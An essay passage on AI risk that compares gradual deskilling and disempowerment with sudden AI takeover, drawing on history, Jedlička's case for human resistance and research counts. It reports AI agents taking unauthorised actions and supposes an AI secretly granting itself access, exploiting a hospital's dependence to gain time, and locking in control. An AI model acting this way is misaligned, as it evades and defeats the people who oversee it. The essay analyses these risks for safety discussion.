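Influence probably depends less on being economically useful than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway's government gets a large part of its revenue from oil and gas, which should make it less dependent on taxpayers, but the country has remained thoroughly democratic. Neither case shows what would happen if a government needed nobody's work, however. Pensioners are a minority that everyone else expects to join, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders.

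### Losing power and losing skill

In January 1986, thousands of print workers at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers went on strike. His company dismissed them and moved production to a new plant at Wapping in east London, where computerised typesetting let it manage with far fewer people. The printers were as skilled as they had been a week earlier, when they could have stopped the papers from appearing, but they lost that power because their employer no longer needed them. They gave up after about a year.

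People can also lose power without machines. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896. The state then adopted a new constitution designed to exclude them, and by 1904 it had fewer than 1,400, even though black voters' ability to judge candidates had not declined.

People can also become less capable without losing control. American naval officers lost the ability to navigate by the stars, but the Navy kept command of its ships, so it could order the lessons brought back. When Norwegian conscripts' intelligence scores fell, there was no sign that Norwegians were losing control of their government.

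A country that wanted early warning would therefore have to track both people's skills and their political influence. Tests of literacy and reasoning would not have detected the printers' loss of influence, and a measure of political influence would not have detected the navigators' loss of skill. The two kinds of loss are most likely to occur together if people lose the skills they use to govern themselves, rather than skills such as using a sextant. Voters who cannot follow an argument about the budget, for example, will find it harder to tell when they should replace a government.

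### Whether the slow path is more plausible

Someone who trusts engineers to build obedient machines has little reason to fear a takeover but can still fear decline. Grey and Segerie classify enfeeblement as a systemic risk, one that arises from how people and institutions use AI, even if no single system misbehaves. The incentives for decline also exist already, because an accountant and her employer can both gain when she delegates work to a machine. A sudden takeover, by contrast, requires a machine that can overpower everyone, has a reason to try, and meets no effective opposition from people or other machines.

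The difference is smaller than it was when Christiano wrote. In 2026, AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, so machines that act against their developers' wishes are no longer hypothetical. Those actions still fell far short of seizing control of a society.

Gradual decline assumes less capable machines than sudden takeover does, but it also assumes more time. In the earlier example of 1,000 specialists with 30-year careers, 667 could still do the work unaided ten years after newcomers stopped learning it. If machines able to seize power arrived within those ten years, enfeeblement would still be at an early stage, because most people would have learned their skills without machines.

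Rapid progress is less of an obstacle to gradual disempowerment than to the fading of abilities, because people can lose influence before a generation retires. The printers lost theirs in days. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their code-writing to Claude in little over a year, although they kept much of the control. Jobs and public offices change hands more slowly than code-writing, but they could still do so much faster than abilities fade.

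Fast progress does not rule out slow decline if the machines turn out to be obedient. People might have extremely capable machines within a few years and then live with them for a century, long enough to forget how to do things. A takeover, a collapse or a decision to stop would cut the decline short. Slow decline is therefore most plausible if people have solved the problem of controlling the machines, or have been lucky enough not to need to.

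Sudden takeover could reasonably receive as much attention as gradual decline, even if it is less likely. A society that declines for twenty years can still change its schools or its laws, while one that loses to a hostile machine may have nobody left to do so.

### Whether people would fight back

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he finds that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, people who lose their jobs have less political influence, which makes it easier to automate more jobs. He wants such accounts to also include feedback that counteracts the decline, such as when people who lose their jobs vote for a government that restricts automation.

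He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers and farm labourers were. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it.

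Jedlička expects resistance from both supporters and opponents of AI. People whose income depends on AI would defend it, and people attached to an AI companion might too. He imagines these "AI-loyalists" in conflict with "anti-AI radicals". He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of job protection, might cope better than the United States, while China's government could control both AI and what people say about it. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a global and permanent loss.

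He calls one possible result a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI change society enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before such AI exists. If enough people believed a prediction of decline and acted in time, they might even prevent it.

Jedlička's historical cases give mixed evidence on whether resistance works. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile machines stayed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the Swing riots he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years after the riots. The Hollywood writers won a contract that forbids studios to make them use AI.

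The writers and Murdoch's printers were both skilled and well organised, and both stayed out for months. But the studios still needed writers, while Murdoch had a plant that could run without his printers. If that is the main reason the results differed, people can resist most effectively before machines can replace them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance that people organise and stop the decline for good. The chance that it continues for 30 years is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. This supports Jedlička's view, since a long decline needs resistance to fail every year. But suppose the annual chance drops to 1% after ten years because people have lost the means to resist. The chance that the decline continues for 30 years is then 0.95¹⁰ × 0.99²⁰, or about 49%. Real resistance would not follow such simple odds,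 and might delay the decline without ending it.

Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues suggest a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolt, though he thinks they give the possibility too little space. Modern surveillance makes their suggestion hard to dismiss, and Jedlička himself writes that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. A defender of the gradual accounts could add that they are warnings about what will happen if present incentives go unchecked, so unlike forecasts, they can leave out the response they are meant to provoke.

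Jedlička is right that a passive population is an assumption that needs defending. Kasirzadeh, like Russell, uses the image of the boiling frog, which illustrates Jedlička's objection. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported that intact frogs tried to escape from slowly heated water, and only frogs whose brains he had removed stayed.

### How decline could prepare for a takeover

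The two paths can overlap. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined people delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". People who later regretted this would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs together would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing course. He said almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing course, though most of them would be machines. At that point, lock-in is hard to distinguish from takeover, because people would already have handed over what the machines would otherwise have to seize.

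Lost skill also makes a deliberate takeover easier to hide. Suppose a company has 100 engineers who understand its systems, and each has a 5% chance of noticing that an AI has secretly given itself access it should not have. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If years later the company has only ten such engineers, each out of practice and with a 2% chance of noticing, that chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Engineers with similar training would often miss the same things, so both figures are probably too high, but the fall would still be large.

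If a hospital can no longer run without an AI system, stopping the system is hard even after someone notices a problem. A manager who suspects the AI but knows that stopping it will harm patients today has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, and the AI could exploit that reluctance to gain time.

Human skill would make the most difference against a machine that was dangerous but not overwhelming. Skills such as long division would hardly matter against one that could release an engineered disease, as in the takeover scenario Chin describes.

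Some measures would help against both gradual decline and sudden takeover. A city that regularly runs its water supply without AI keeps its engineers in practice and can also disconnect a system that misbehaves. Other measures reduce the risk of takeover but can increase dependence. For example, a company may use one AI to monitor another because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce. The monitor could catch a dangerous action, but the company would come to depend on it, like the people in Forster's "The Machine Stops" who depend on a Mending Apparatus that nobody can repair by hand. To avoid this, the company would have to keep paying people to check some of the work themselves, even when they find fewer problems than the monitor does.

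Competition increases the risk of both gradual decline and sudden takeover. Grey and Segerie point out that pressure to deploy AI quickly can leave developers less time to make it safe. A hospital that has already let its specialists go would find it hard to wait for a safer version.

### How little AI research covers deskilling

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction to AI. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Only ten dealt with cognitive and mental health, the category that included deskilling. Most safety papers covered false information, discrimination and hate speech, and fewer covered malicious use or violent, sexual and illegal content.

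Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar pattern in technical reports on the main AI models from seven American and Chinese companies, which gave little attention to cognitive and mental health. They suggest several reasons, including the law, commercial interest and academics' habit of following industry. The most convincing is that some harms are easier to see than others. A researcher can find an insult in a single chatbot answer, but would have to follow users for months to see a loss of skill.

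The count is probably too low, because a search of titles and abstracts finds only papers that use the chosen words there. Shen and Tamkin's title uses "skill formation" and Liu and colleagues' uses "independent performance", so a search for "deskilling" in titles would miss both. Many relevant studies also appear outside AI conferences. The Polish endoscopy study was published in a medical journal, and psychology and human-computer interaction have their own conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard did search one conference with a more social focus, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and found that false information was the dominant topic there too.

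The count also cannot show whether sudden takeover draws attention away from gradual decline, because it did not include loss of control to AI. It did include some misuse that could cause a catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons. Deskilling clearly gets less attention at these conferences than hate speech does, but finding out whether it also gets less than takeover would require another search, ideally one that involves reading the papers.
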